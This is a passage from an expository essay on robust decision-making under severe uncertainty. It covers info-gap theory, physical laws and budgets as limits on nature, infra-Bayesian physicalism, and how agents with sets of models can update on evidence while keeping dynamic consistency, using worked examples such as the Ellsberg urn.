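Info-gap theory avoids choosing a radius by asking how large the set could become before a decision fails. The engineer Ben-Haim (2010) recommends it for cases where nobody knows how wrong the best estimate may be. The agent specifies the lowest reward it can accept and a family of sets U(α) that grow outwards from the estimate as α increases. The robustness of a decision is

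**the largest α for which the worst reward over U(α) is still acceptable,**

and the agent takes the decision with the greatest robustness.

*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) works through a case with the same two assets as above, whose estimated payoffs are 16 and 14. If U(α) contains every pair of payoffs within a straight-line distance α of the estimate, the worst payoff has the same formula as before, with α in place of r.

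| Portfolio | Worst payoff at α = 5 | Robustness, target 14 | Robustness, target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first asset | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 percent in the first | 11.6 | 1.7 | 7.2 |

The 60–40 split is the most robust portfolio if the target is 10, but the investor should put everything into the first asset if the target is 14.

Sniedovich proves that info-gap is a special case of Wald's maximin model, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from earlier theories. In the maximin version, the agent chooses both a decision and a value of α, and nature then chooses a point in U(α). The agent scores α if the reward at that point is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The best worst-case score equals the greatest robustness that any decision achieves.

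Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can still recommend different decisions. Suppose the investor needs a payoff of 14 and knows that α may be as large as 5. Neither portfolio in the table can guarantee that payoff. Maximin picks the 60–40 split, whose worst payoff is higher, while info-gap picks the first asset, which reaches the target over a wider range of errors. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe the info-gap choice as maximin by assuming a suitable α, here 2, but points out that investors cannot adjust their own beliefs this way.

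Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are each partly right. Sniedovich's theorem holds because he builds the target into the maximin payoff, whereas Ben-Haim compares info-gap with maximin applied to the reward itself. In practice, an agent using info-gap supplies a target instead of a radius. This helps if the target is set externally, such as by a debt that falls due. Ben-Haim acknowledges that deciding how much robustness is enough remains a value judgment.

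Sniedovich's more damaging criticism is that a decision's robustness depends only on the payoffs between the estimate and the nearest failure. Enlarging the region of possible payoffs beyond that point doesn't change the robustness, even if the region is infinite. But if the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and robustness near a bad estimate is of little use. Moving the estimate from (16, 14) to (20, 20) changes the best share in the first asset from 60 to 50 percent and raises the best portfolio's apparent robustness from 7.2 to 14.1.

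Ben-Haim answers that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually grow without limit, and that it measures only how wrong the estimate can be, without assuming the estimate is correct. The sets do grow without limit, but the ranking doesn't depend on anything beyond the first failure. If project A meets its target for errors up to 7 and fails for all larger ones, while project B fails only for errors between 6 and 6.1, info-gap ranks A above B, although B succeeds for almost all errors.

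Ben-Haim also cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions any change that increases robustness also makes success more likely. Where they apply, they give a good reason to maximise robustness even when the probabilities are unknown. They cannot apply to every case like A and B, because B is more likely to succeed whenever large errors are common.

The shape of the sets also matters. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes Sprenger's remark that the choice of metric is likely to affect the outcome and that authors often don't discuss it. The choice does affect the outcome in the two-asset example. If U(α) lets each payoff be wrong by up to α separately, the worst case lowers every portfolio's payoff by exactly α, so the investor should put everything into the first asset, whether the target is 10 or 14.

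## Physical laws, rates of change and budgets as limits on nature

A river can carry only as much water as its valley supplies, but a set of models defined by total variation distance allows floods of any height. In the river example from the last section, with a radius of 0.1, nature can raise the average yearly peak from 1.1 to 3 metres by moving a tenth of the probability to a 20-metre flood. If rain and snowmelt could never lift the river above 3 metres, nature could raise the average only to 1.3 metres. An agent can know such a cap from the valley's geography, even if the record of past peaks is short.

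### Laws that leave something open

The decision rule accounts for a physical law by excluding models that violate it. Nature can still choose any of the remaining models, so the agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to what the law leaves undetermined.

Suppose an agent pumps x litres of water into a pipe with two outlets. Nature decides how much comes out of each, subject to a conservation law:

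**y₁ + y₂ = x, with y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0.**

Suppose an agent pumps x litres of water, and nature chooses how much leaves by each of two outlets, y₁ and y₂. A litre is worth 1 at the first outlet and 0.5 at the second, so the reward is y₁ + 0.5y₂. Conservation of water requires y₁ = x − y₂, so the reward equals x − 0.5y₂. This is lowest when all the water leaves by the second outlet, so the agent is guaranteed at least 0.5x. Without the conservation law, nature could make the water vanish, and the guarantee would be 0. If pumping costs 0.3 a litre, the agent should pump only if it can rely on the law.

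The ban on negative amounts matters as much as the equation. Without it, nature could set y₁ to −1,000 and y₂ to x + 1,000, which still add up to x but give a reward of 0.5x − 500. A true law can also fail to improve the guarantee. If only water from the first outlet had value, nature would send everything to the second, and the guarantee would be 0 with or without conservation. A further law might help in that case. If at least 30 percent of the water always reaches the first outlet, the guarantee is 0.3x for the agent that values only that outlet and 0.65x for the original agent.

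Giving the agent the whole of physics would not work, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. An exact description of the real world as a Markov process would need an astronomical number of states. Any family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, if only because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent.

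In their framework, a model therefore assigns each action a set of distributions over what the agent may observe, and nature can choose from that set in a new way every round. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour fits only a looser set, and people may react to what the robot did earlier. Several models can be true at once. "Water is conserved" and "water is conserved and 30 percent reaches the first outlet" may both hold, and the second gives the higher guarantee. (A later section explains how an agent can learn which laws hold.)

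### Limits on speed

Other laws restrict how fast things change. Suppose the coin with the hidden mechanism from the section on timing now has a 0.7 chance of heads, and the mechanism can change this chance by at most 0.01 per toss. An agent that keeps guessing heads can expect at least 0.69 + 0.68 + … + 0.60 = 6.45 correct guesses in the next ten tosses. Without this limit, the best guarantee is 5, which the agent gets by guessing at random. After twenty tosses the chance may have fallen to 0.5, and knowing the starting chance no longer helps.

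Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a planner on this idea. They have in mind problems such as steering a glider through changing air. The planner knows exactly how the environment works at present but has no forecast. For a given state and action, let pₜ be the distribution of the next state at time t. The limit on nature is

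**W(pₜ, pₜ₊ₖ) ≤ L · k,**

where W is Wasserstein distance, k is the number of steps between the two times and L is the greatest change allowed per step. A similar limit applies to rewards.

Finding the worst sequence of models is hard because each choice restricts the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner only requires a model k steps ahead to lie within L · k of the present one. This looser set includes every sequence that obeys the real limit, so its worst case is still a valid lower bound, but it also includes some that break the limit. Suppose L is 0.1 and a path has a hole one square away on each side. Nature may then push the agent into the left hole with probability 0.3 three steps from now, and into the right hole with probability 0.4 one step later. Those two distributions are 0.7 apart, seven times the limit for one step.

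The planner searches a tree in which the agent picks the best action and nature then shifts probability towards the worst next state, as far as the limit allows. The tree grows exponentially with depth. With ten states and four actions, a search six steps deep can have about four billion endpoints. Lecarpentier and Rachelson acknowledge that the method is computationally intensive.

The test used a small grid. The agent starts between two goals, closer to the one on the right. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives a reward of −1. At first every move works as intended, but over time one or both of the bridges to the goals become slippery. The table gives average discounted rewards.

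| Bridge that becomes slippery | Worst-case planner | Planner that expects no change | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Both equally | −0.03 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| Right | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.66 |

The worst-case planner always sets off to the left. It does about 0.5 worse than the planner that expects no change if the left bridge deteriorates, and about 1.45 better if the right one does. No planner can truly outperform one that knows the future, so the small differences that suggest otherwise must be sampling noise.

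The test was also easy. L was 1, which lets nature redirect an entire move within two steps if neighbouring squares are one unit apart. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, liked the constraints but wanted a comparison with at least one more method from earlier research.

Later work on changing environments has gone in several directions. Chandak and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2020 to forecast how well a policy will perform in future instead of planning for the worst change. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, kept the worst case and applied the speed limit to neural networks that control simulated robots. In their setting, a few physical parameters determine all the transition probabilities. For a pendulum, these might be its mass and the length of its rod. Standard robust training lets nature choose a new mass and length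 at every step, although a real rod changes only gradually as it wears. Zouitine and colleagues require instead that

**‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L,**

where ψₜ is the list of parameters at step t.

Because the values nature can choose depend on its previous ones, the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies. Zouitine and colleagues restore it by adding ψ to the state and letting nature choose only the change in ψ. This works if the agent can see ψ. If it can't, there may be no optimal policy that depends on the visible state alone, and the method may not converge.

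The agents trained on five simulated bodies, including a hopper and a humanoid. Each body had three uncertain parameters, scaled to run from 0 to 1. L limited each parameter's change to 0.001 per step, so crossing the full range took at least 1,000 steps. The scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the score of an agent with no robust training and 1 is the score of an agent trained with nature free to change the parameters at any speed.

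| Training | Worst case, slow change | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, no adversary | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| No speed limit, agent sees parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Speed limit, agent sees parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The second and fourth rows are the best to compare, because those agents have the same information and differ only in the nature they trained against. When the parameters drift slowly, the speed limit more than doubles the score. When the parameters are fixed at their worst values, the limit gives no clear advantage, since 1.02 is practically the same as 1 given the variation between runs, and the agent that sees the parameters does worse with the limit than without it. The benefit also depends on the training method. When Zouitine and colleagues added the speed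 limit to another robust algorithm, RARL, the score under slow change was 1.46, no better than training on random parameters.

They also let the parameters change up to 100 times as fast as in training, and their agents still outperformed agents trained the standard way. But these changes were random, so the test doesn't show that the agents could withstand an adversary that changed the parameters that fast.

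For agents that cannot see the parameters, Zouitine and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the worst-case value can change. The limit is weak when the discount factor is close to 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities change by at most 0.001 per step. The limit then allows the value to change by up to 9.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 100, so after about ten steps it rules out almost nothing.

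### Limits on number

Nature may be able to do serious harm at any moment but only a few times. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim turned this idea into a widely used method for planning under constraints. Each of n uncertain coefficients has an estimate and a range around it. Nature may move at most Γ of them to the ends of their ranges, and the plan must satisfy its constraint whichever ones nature picks. If the true errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that the plan violates its constraint is at most

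**exp(−Γ²/2n).**

Suppose a van will carry 100 parcels, each listed at 1 kilogram but possibly up to 0.2 kilograms heavier or lighter. A planner who allows for every parcel being as heavy as possible needs a capacity of 120 kilograms. With Γ at 25, the planner allows for only 25 parcels being that heavy, so 105 kilograms is enough, and the chance of overloading the van is at most 4.4 percent. If each parcel is equally likely to be 0.2 kilograms over or under, the chance is about 0.6 percent.

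In that last case all 100 weights are wrong, so the true weights lie outside the set the planner allowed for. The plan still works because most of the errors cancel. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet point out that, in general, the probability that a robust plan fails can be far lower than the probability that the true values fall outside the set. In their example, the set keeps each error between −1 and 1 and the square root of the sum of squared errors below ρ. If the errors are independent and average zero, a plan that is safe throughout this set fails with probability at most exp(−ρ²/2), however many errors there are. Setting ρ to 2.45 limits that probability to about 5 percent.

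Cancellation also explains why Γ can grow more slowly than n. To keep Bertsimas and Sim's bound at 5 percent, the planner needs a Γ of about 25 for 100 parcels but only about 245 for 10,000. Because a plan with fewer uncertain coefficients needs a smaller budget, some later models let Γ vary with the plan.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, bring budgets to decisions with many steps. Their agent has a reference model, and nature may depart from it at most D times. In the version that is easy to solve, nature decides as it goes along, and the agent sees each departure after it happens. The best guaranteed value with d departures left is

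**the max over actions of the smaller of two values: the value if nature follows the reference model and keeps d, and the worst value if it departs and keeps d − 1.**

In a ten-step task where each step gives a reward of 1 unless nature makes it fail, the agent is guaranteed a total of 8 if nature can cause at most two failures. Without a limit, nature can make every step fail, so the agent is guaranteed nothing.

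The budget D can be set from an estimate of how often departures occur. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for a number of departures that nature exceeds with only a small chosen probability, provided that departures are independent. If each of the ten steps has a 5 percent chance of failing, the formula gives 3.5 at the 95 percent level, so a budget of three is safe. The formula is slightly cautious here, because the exact probability of two or fewer failures is 98.8 percent.

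The agent has no choices to make in the ten-step task, but in general the best action depends on how many departures nature has left, so the agent has to keep count. Suppose a driver makes one delivery a day for two days, and at most one storm will come. A sheltered long route has a payoff of 3 on either day, and an exposed short route has a payoff of 5 in good weather. A storm would cut the short route's payoff to 2 on the first day, when the load is sturdy, and to 0 on the second day, when the load is fragile.

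| Plan | Storm on day one | Storm on day two | No storm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route both days | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short route both days | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Short, then long | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Short, then short again only after a storm | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The best plan exposes the sturdy load. Nature then does the most harm by sending the storm at once, for a loss of 3, because otherwise the driver will take the sheltered route with the fragile load. Once the storm has passed, the short route is safe. Under this plan, nature uses up its budget where the damage is small, and the driver loses less than by burning energy to make nature unable to send the storm.

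This works only if the driver can tell when nature has used its budget. Mannor and colleagues mention storms and market crashes as obvious departures from the reference model. An event that is extremely unlikely under that model can also count as a departure. A whole-number budget doesn't fit when small departures are common and large ones rare, so Mannor and colleagues also describe a version in which a departure halfway to the edge of nature's range uses half a unit.

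The problem is much harder if nature must choose in advance which states will depart from the reference model and the agent cannot see this choice. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general, but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

They tested the easier version on a simulated shop with room for 20 items and about ten customers on a normal day. On rare days, 20 customers arrived at once. Over 100 days, a policy with a budget close to the expected number of such rushes did about as well as one given the true chance of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, as the formula for choosing D requires.

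### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent can observe litres, storms and failed steps, but not the particles and fields that laws of physics mostly concern. If its hypotheses describe only its own observations, it can't state such a law without adding extremely complicated rules that translate particles into, say, camera pixels.

Kosoy described one result of this in a podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI may consider the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all the camera's pixels are black. A physicist would reject this as absurdly contrived, but stated in terms of pixels, it is hardly more complicated than the hypothesis that physics stays the same, so a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't rule it out.

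Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, tries to state hypotheses without taking the agent's point of view. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs, where a pair consists of a possible history of the physical universe and an output for every possible program. A hypothesis can link the two, for example by requiring the number on a computer's screen to match the output of the program the computer is running.

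The theory counts a program as running if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The agent uses this test to locate itself in the universe. For example, its program might take the sight of a red room as input and decide which hand to lift. If the universe would look different had the program decided differently, the universe is running the program with a red room as input, so a hypothesis describing such a universe predicts that the agent will see a red room.

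Kosoy hopes to treat quantum mechanics as a partial law of this kind. The law would apply the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results, to each measurable quantity separately, but would not specify the correlations between quantities. For example, if two yes-or-no quantities each have a ½ chance of "yes", the chance that both are "yes" could be anything from 0 to ½. Kosoy believes this reproduces the usual predictions, but was fully confident of the proof only in some simple cases.

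In this theory, the agent's goals depend on which programs are running and what they output. The goals must obey the monotonicity principle, under which an additional running program can never make things worse. This is because the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the universe might leave out finer detail, so unknown programs could be running beneath the level of quantum fields.

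This, combined with the worst case, makes it pointless to want a program not to run. Suppose the agent can either ensure that a program runs or do its best to stop it.

| The agent's goal | Worst case if it makes the program run | Worst case if it tries to stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| The program is worth 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The program is worth −5 | −5 | −5 |

If the program is bad, the worst case is that it runs no matter what the agent does. Every policy then gets the same −5, which cancels when policies are compared. The hypothesis of certain doom in the section on prior weights cancels in the same way. Such a goal could never affect the agent's behaviour, so the theory excludes it.

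However, some of the things people most want to prevent would count as programs here. Filan gave the example of two programs, one that amounts to a happy life and another that amounts to the life of somebody who wishes they did not exist. The agent cannot want the first to run and the second not to. A designer could make the happy life worth 10 and the miserable one worth 0, but the agent would then give up nothing to end the misery. Filan found the principle counterintuitive. Kosoy called it the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory and admitted to not yet understanding it well.

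The theory puts no upper limit on the probability that the bad program keeps running unseen, because its method for working out which programs are running always leaves room for more of them. If the agent could rule out every model in which that probability exceeds 10 percent, trying to stop the program would raise the worst case from −5 to −0.5.

### When an assumed law is false

Appel and Kosoy define a learner's regret against a model only for environments that obey that model, so their bounds do not apply if the law is false. The agent's loss then depends on what it did because it trusted the law.

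In the pipe example, suppose half the water leaks away and the rest leaves by the second outlet. Each litre pumped then brings in 0.25 and costs 0.3, so the agent loses 0.05 per litre. If all the water leaks, the agent loses 0.3 per litre. In the coin example, if the chance of heads drops to 0.3 at once instead of drifting, an agent that keeps guessing heads can expect to be right three times in ten, compared with five if it guessed at random.

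The driver who counts storms is especially vulnerable if the budget is wrong, because the plan takes more risk after the first storm. If a second storm comes, the driver earns only 2, while the long route would have earned 6 over the two days whatever the weather. Budgets that assume failures are independent are often wrong in this way, because failures tend to share causes. One weather system can bring two storms, and a faulty scale can understate the weight of all 100 parcels.

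The agent can guard against a small leak by assuming a weaker law, that the pipe loses no more than a tenth of the water. This lowers its guarantee from 0.5x to 0.45x. It can also give the conservation law a prior weight of w and put the rest on the hypothesis that any amount may vanish. Pumping then scores (0.5w − 0.3)x, so the agent pumps if w is above 0.6, though it may still lose the whole cost of pumping if the law is false. If it can measure the flow at both outlets, a shortfall larger than the meters' error shows that water is escaping, and the agent can switch off the pump after pumping only the first few litres.

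## Updating on evidence without contradicting earlier plans

An agent that meters the flow from its pipe has to revise its models when the readings come in. A Bayesian with a single model can do this without abandoning an earlier plan, because the act that looks best after the evidence is the one it would have planned for that evidence beforehand. Economists call this property dynamic consistency. An agent with a set of models can lack this property. In the section on linked choices, for example, the agent planned to gamble half the time in the second state but preferred to pass once it got there.

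### Hearing that the ball is not yellow

This example again uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A winning bet pays 1. Someone draws a ball and tells the player only whether it is yellow. If it is, the player receives 1; otherwise, the player bets on red or black.

Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow, which guarantees 1/3. The player therefore plans to bet on black.

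The obvious way to handle the news is to apply Bayes' rule to each model separately. If black has probability λ, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + λ, and

**P(red, given not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + λ).**

The updated probability of red runs from 1/3, when λ is 2/3, to 1, when λ is 0, while that of black runs from 2/3 down to 0. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees nothing, so the player abandons the plan and bets on red. The payoff on yellow had been a hedge, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, but it no longer offers that protection once the player knows that the ball isn't yellow.

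No other rule that revises the models based only on the evidence can fix this. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare the game with another that differs only in the payoff for yellow.

| Payoff if the ball is yellow | Guarantee if the player plans black | Guarantee if the player plans red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The player should plan to bet on black in one game and red in the other. But the two games become identical once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, so a player who considers only what can still happen must make the same bet in both and break one of the plans. If the player updates each model by Bayes' rule, they bet on red in both games and break the plan to bet on black. Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the models that made the evidence most probable.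 The only model left here is the urn with sixty black balls, so the player bets on black in both games and breaks the plan to bet on red.

### Epstein and Schneider's larger set

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep Bayes' rule for each model and change the set instead. They consider agents that follow the maximin rule at every stage and give every event a positive probability at the outset. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, they prove, exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each model by Bayes' rule. Rectangular here means that the agent can take the probabilities of the next piece of news from one model, and the probabilities of what follows each piece of news from others, and the combination will still be in the set. (The same freedom lets robust MDPs be solved backwards.)

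The urn's set is not rectangular. Let y be the probability of yellow and ρ the probability of red given "not yellow". Across the set, y runs from 0 to 2/3 and ρ from 1/3 to 1, but every model satisfies

**(1 − y) · ρ = 1/3,**

because a third of the balls are red. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one drops this equation and admits every pair of values. The plan to bet on black is worth y + (1 − y)(1 − ρ), and nature can now choose y = 0 and ρ = 1, which makes a red ball certain.

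| Plan | Guarantee, original set | Guarantee, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black if not yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red if not yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The player now plans to bet on red and does so. This removes the contradiction, but only because the player has become too pessimistic to make the original plan. Epstein and Schneider's own, less extreme version of the urn limits the probability of black to between 1/6 and 1/2. The guarantee on black or yellow then falls from 2/3 to 4/9, while red or yellow still guarantees 1/2. The ranking therefore reverses here too, and they accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case.

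They also point out that the enlarged set represents the agent's preferences, including the effects of reasoning backwards from later choices, rather than what the agent thinks possible. The player can therefore use the set without believing that the urn might contain only red balls. This is a fair defence of the set, but the player still gives up a known two-thirds chance of winning for one that may be as low as a third.

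Whether working backwards adds models to the set depends on the order of the news. If the player first hears whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every model gives red a probability of 1/3 and the models differ only in how they split the rest between black and yellow. The set is also rectangular if the agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time. For example, an investor might think that a price has a 40 to 60 percent chance of rising each day, whatever happened before. Nature can then choose a probability in that range separately each day, so working backwards adds no models.

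Hansen and Sargent's fixed limit on relative entropy lies between these cases. The set it defines has to be enlarged, but Epstein and Schneider know of no intuitive choice that enlarging it would reverse, though they cannot prove that none exists. Hansen and Sargent instead allow nature, after each observation, only as much relative entropy as the worst-case model for the agent's chosen plan would still use, so the updated set depends on the plan as well as the evidence.

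Other rules for choosing under uncertainty face similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition much like rectangularity for a rule that puts weights on the models and penalises disagreement among them. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that value a stream of consumption by working backwards. Under a standard monotonicity assumption, becoming better off by the same amount in every state cannot change such an agent's aversion to uncertainty.

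### Keeping the value of what did not happen

The infra-Bayesian repair leaves the original set alone and gives each model a memory. After evidence E, a model becomes a pair (m, b). The measure m contains the model's original probabilities for the outcomes that remain possible, without scaling them up to add to 1. The offset b is the expected utility that the model assigned to the branches the evidence has ruled out. The agent scores an act by

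**the minimum, over all pairs (m, b), of (the sum of utilities weighted by m) + b.**

When more evidence arrives, the agent removes the excluded outcomes from m and adds their expected utility to b.

In the urn, a model that gives black probability λ keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and λ on black. If yellow would have paid 1, the offset is 2/3 − λ. A bet on black then scores λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3 under every model. A bet on red scores 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ, which can be as low as 1/3, so the player bets on black, as planned. If yellow would have paid 0, the offset is 0, and the player bets on red, also as planned.

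The offset matters most when the models disagree about how likely the evidence was. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has either an infection or an allergy and has no probabilities for the two. A fever will appear overnight with probability 0.5 under the infection model and 0.01 under the allergy model. If it does, the doctor can give or withhold a drug. Giving it is worth 0.9 for an infection and 0.1 for an allergy, while withholding it is worth 0.2 for an infection and 0.8 for an allergy. If no fever appears, the doctor does nothing, which is worth 0.4 for an infection and 0.8 for an allergy.

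When the fever appears, the offset is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the infection model and 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 for the allergy model.

| Method | Drug: infection, allergy | No drug: infection, allergy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each model | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | No drug |
| Unnormalised, without offset | 0.45, 0.001 | 0.1, 0.008 | No drug |
| Unnormalised, with offset | 0.65, 0.793 | 0.3, 0.8 | Drug |

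The fever is fifty times as likely under the infection model, so the allergy model should presumably matter less than before. Without the offset, the allergy model would determine the decision, because multiplying its utilities by 0.01 makes them tiny and the minimum selects the lowest score. The worse a model predicted the evidence, the more influence it would have. The offset corrects this by counting the good outcome that the allergy model predicted for a night without fever. The infection model then gives the lowest score for both acts, so the doctor gives the drug.

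Aryal and colleagues finish the update by shifting and rescaling the scores so that a utility of 0 everywhere scores 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere scores 1. Here they subtract 0.2 and divide by 0.5, which turns the two lowest scores, 0.65 and 0.3, back into 0.9 and 0.2 and keeps the acts in the same order. If there is only one model, this step removes the offset and divides by the probability of the evidence, which is Bayes' rule.

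The rule needs a utility function, because the offset is an amount of utility. If the outcome without fever were worth 0.2 under the allergy model instead of 0.8, the offset would be 0.198. Giving the drug would then score 0.199 in the worst case and withholding it 0.206, so the doctor would withhold it, although nothing about the feverish patient has changed. An infra-Bayesian's updated set is therefore useful only to someone with the same goals, whereas a Bayesian can publish updated probabilities for others to combine with their own goals.

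The offset can also depend on the agent's policy if a predictor is involved. In the counterfactual mugging from the section on timing, the offset includes the predictor's reward for a policy of paying, so the agent still pays after seeing tails.

One of the theory's developers has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work contains an equivalent rule, stated in terms of preferences instead of measures and offsets. The developer considers the combination with learning theory the new part.

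### Evidence that widens every interval

An agent that updates each of its models separately can become less certain whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent can keep a bet that pays 1 on heads or sell it for 0.4. The agent keeps the bet, since it is worth 0.5 under every model. Someone then draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportion, and offers to say whether the coin and the ball "match". They match if the coin shows heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow.

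If black has probability p, the chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. The chance of heads is p after a match and 1 − p after a mismatch. Because p can be anything from 0 to 1, learning either result widens the probability of heads from exactly ½ to anything from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

After either answer, the bet guarantees nothing, so the player sells it for 0.4. A player who foresees this will pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer. Savage complained that the maximin rule can make evidence worthless, but here the evidence has negative value, even though it is free and the player could ignore it.

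A rectangular set removes the conflict by letting nature use a different p after each answer. The player then no longer minds hearing the answer. But with p = 0 after a match and p = 1 after a mismatch, the player values the bet on heads at 0 from the start, even though the coin is fair, and so sells at once.

The infra-Bayesian player keeps the bet. After a match, the offset includes ½(1 − p) from the mismatch branch, where the player would also have kept the bet. Keeping it therefore scores ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ under every model, so the uncertainty about the urn cancels, as it did before the answer. Selling scores 0.2 + ½(1 − p), which can be as low as 0.2.

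### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such cases undermine the idea that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Their test is whether people would stand by their choices after seeing everything those choices imply, and they think the urn choices pass only if the player chooses once and learns nothing along the way. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the article, shows what happens when different kinds of player learn whether the ball is yellow.

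A naive player doesn't foresee the change of mind. If offered a free bet on red or yellow, this player will instead pay 0.01 to play the game with the announcement, planning to bet on black. After hearing "not yellow", the player switches to red. Whatever the colour of the ball, the player ends up with the payoff of the free bet minus 0.01.

A sophisticated player foresees that hearing the news will lead to a bet on red, for an overall guarantee of 1/3, while committing to black or yellow without hearing the news guarantees 2/3. The player will therefore pay up to 1/3 to avoid free information.

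A player who always sticks to the plan avoids both problems but is influenced by sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays 0, or 1 if the player pays a fee before the draw. At a fee of 0.3, paying and planning to bet on black guarantees an expected payoff of about 0.37, against 0.33 for not paying and planning to bet on red. The player therefore pays, and bets on black after learning "not yellow". At a fee of 0.35, the player doesn't pay, and bets on red after the same news. The size of the fee changes the bet, even though the remaining bets are the same in both cases and the decision about the fee can no longer be changed.

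Hanany and Klibanoff have a maximin player discard the models that would upset the plan. In the game where yellow pays 1, for example, the player can discard every urn with fewer than fifteen black balls. After the news, black then guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, the same as red, so the player can stick to the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the player has learned nothing that would rule out those urns, and that the same player keeps them in the game where yellow pays 0.

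They object that Epstein and Schneider's approach covers only some kinds of news, such as whether the ball is red. They argue that a theory of rational choice should also cover the case where the player learns whether the ball is yellow. Epstein and Schneider can in fact handle that case by enlarging the set. The better objection is that enlarging the set reverses the choices the theory was meant to explain.

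Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue more generally that sets of models are not beliefs as economists use the word, because beliefs should change only in response to facts and plans based on them should survive those changes. They argue that sets of models cannot meet both conditions. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit from everyday life, where avoiding unknown odds makes sense because the person offering a bet can often influence the odds or knows more about them. People misapply this habit in experiments where nobody can change the urn.

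### The replies

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that the naive player is irrational but defends the others. His argument relies on a second property, consequentialism, which requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen. Together with dynamic consistency, it is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate. A theory that allows those choices without restriction must therefore give up one of the two properties. Siniscalchi thinks that which one to favor is a matter of taste, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein are presenting their own taste as a standard of rationality.

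On this view, ignorance benefits the sophisticated player because it commits the player to the preferred bet, not because the player dislikes information. A player who could commit to any plan would never be worse off with more information, since the player could choose a plan that doesn't depend on it.

Siniscalchi illustrates the trade-off with a game in which information is useful. Without news, the player can bet either on "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3, or on black, which guarantees 0. A player who first learns whether the ball is yellow can plan to bet on black after "not yellow" and on yellow otherwise, which guarantees 2/3. The news raises the guarantee by 1/3 for a player who can commit to this plan, but not at all for one who will switch to red after "not yellow".

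Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that the player, unlike a smoker who flushes away cigarettes to resist a physical craving, is fighting a way of reasoning that the player is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that if people have reflected on their preferences and kept them, theorists must take those preferences as given. That may be enough for a theory that describes behaviour. But someone designing an agent can choose its updating rule, and has little reason to pick one that the agent will pay to escape.

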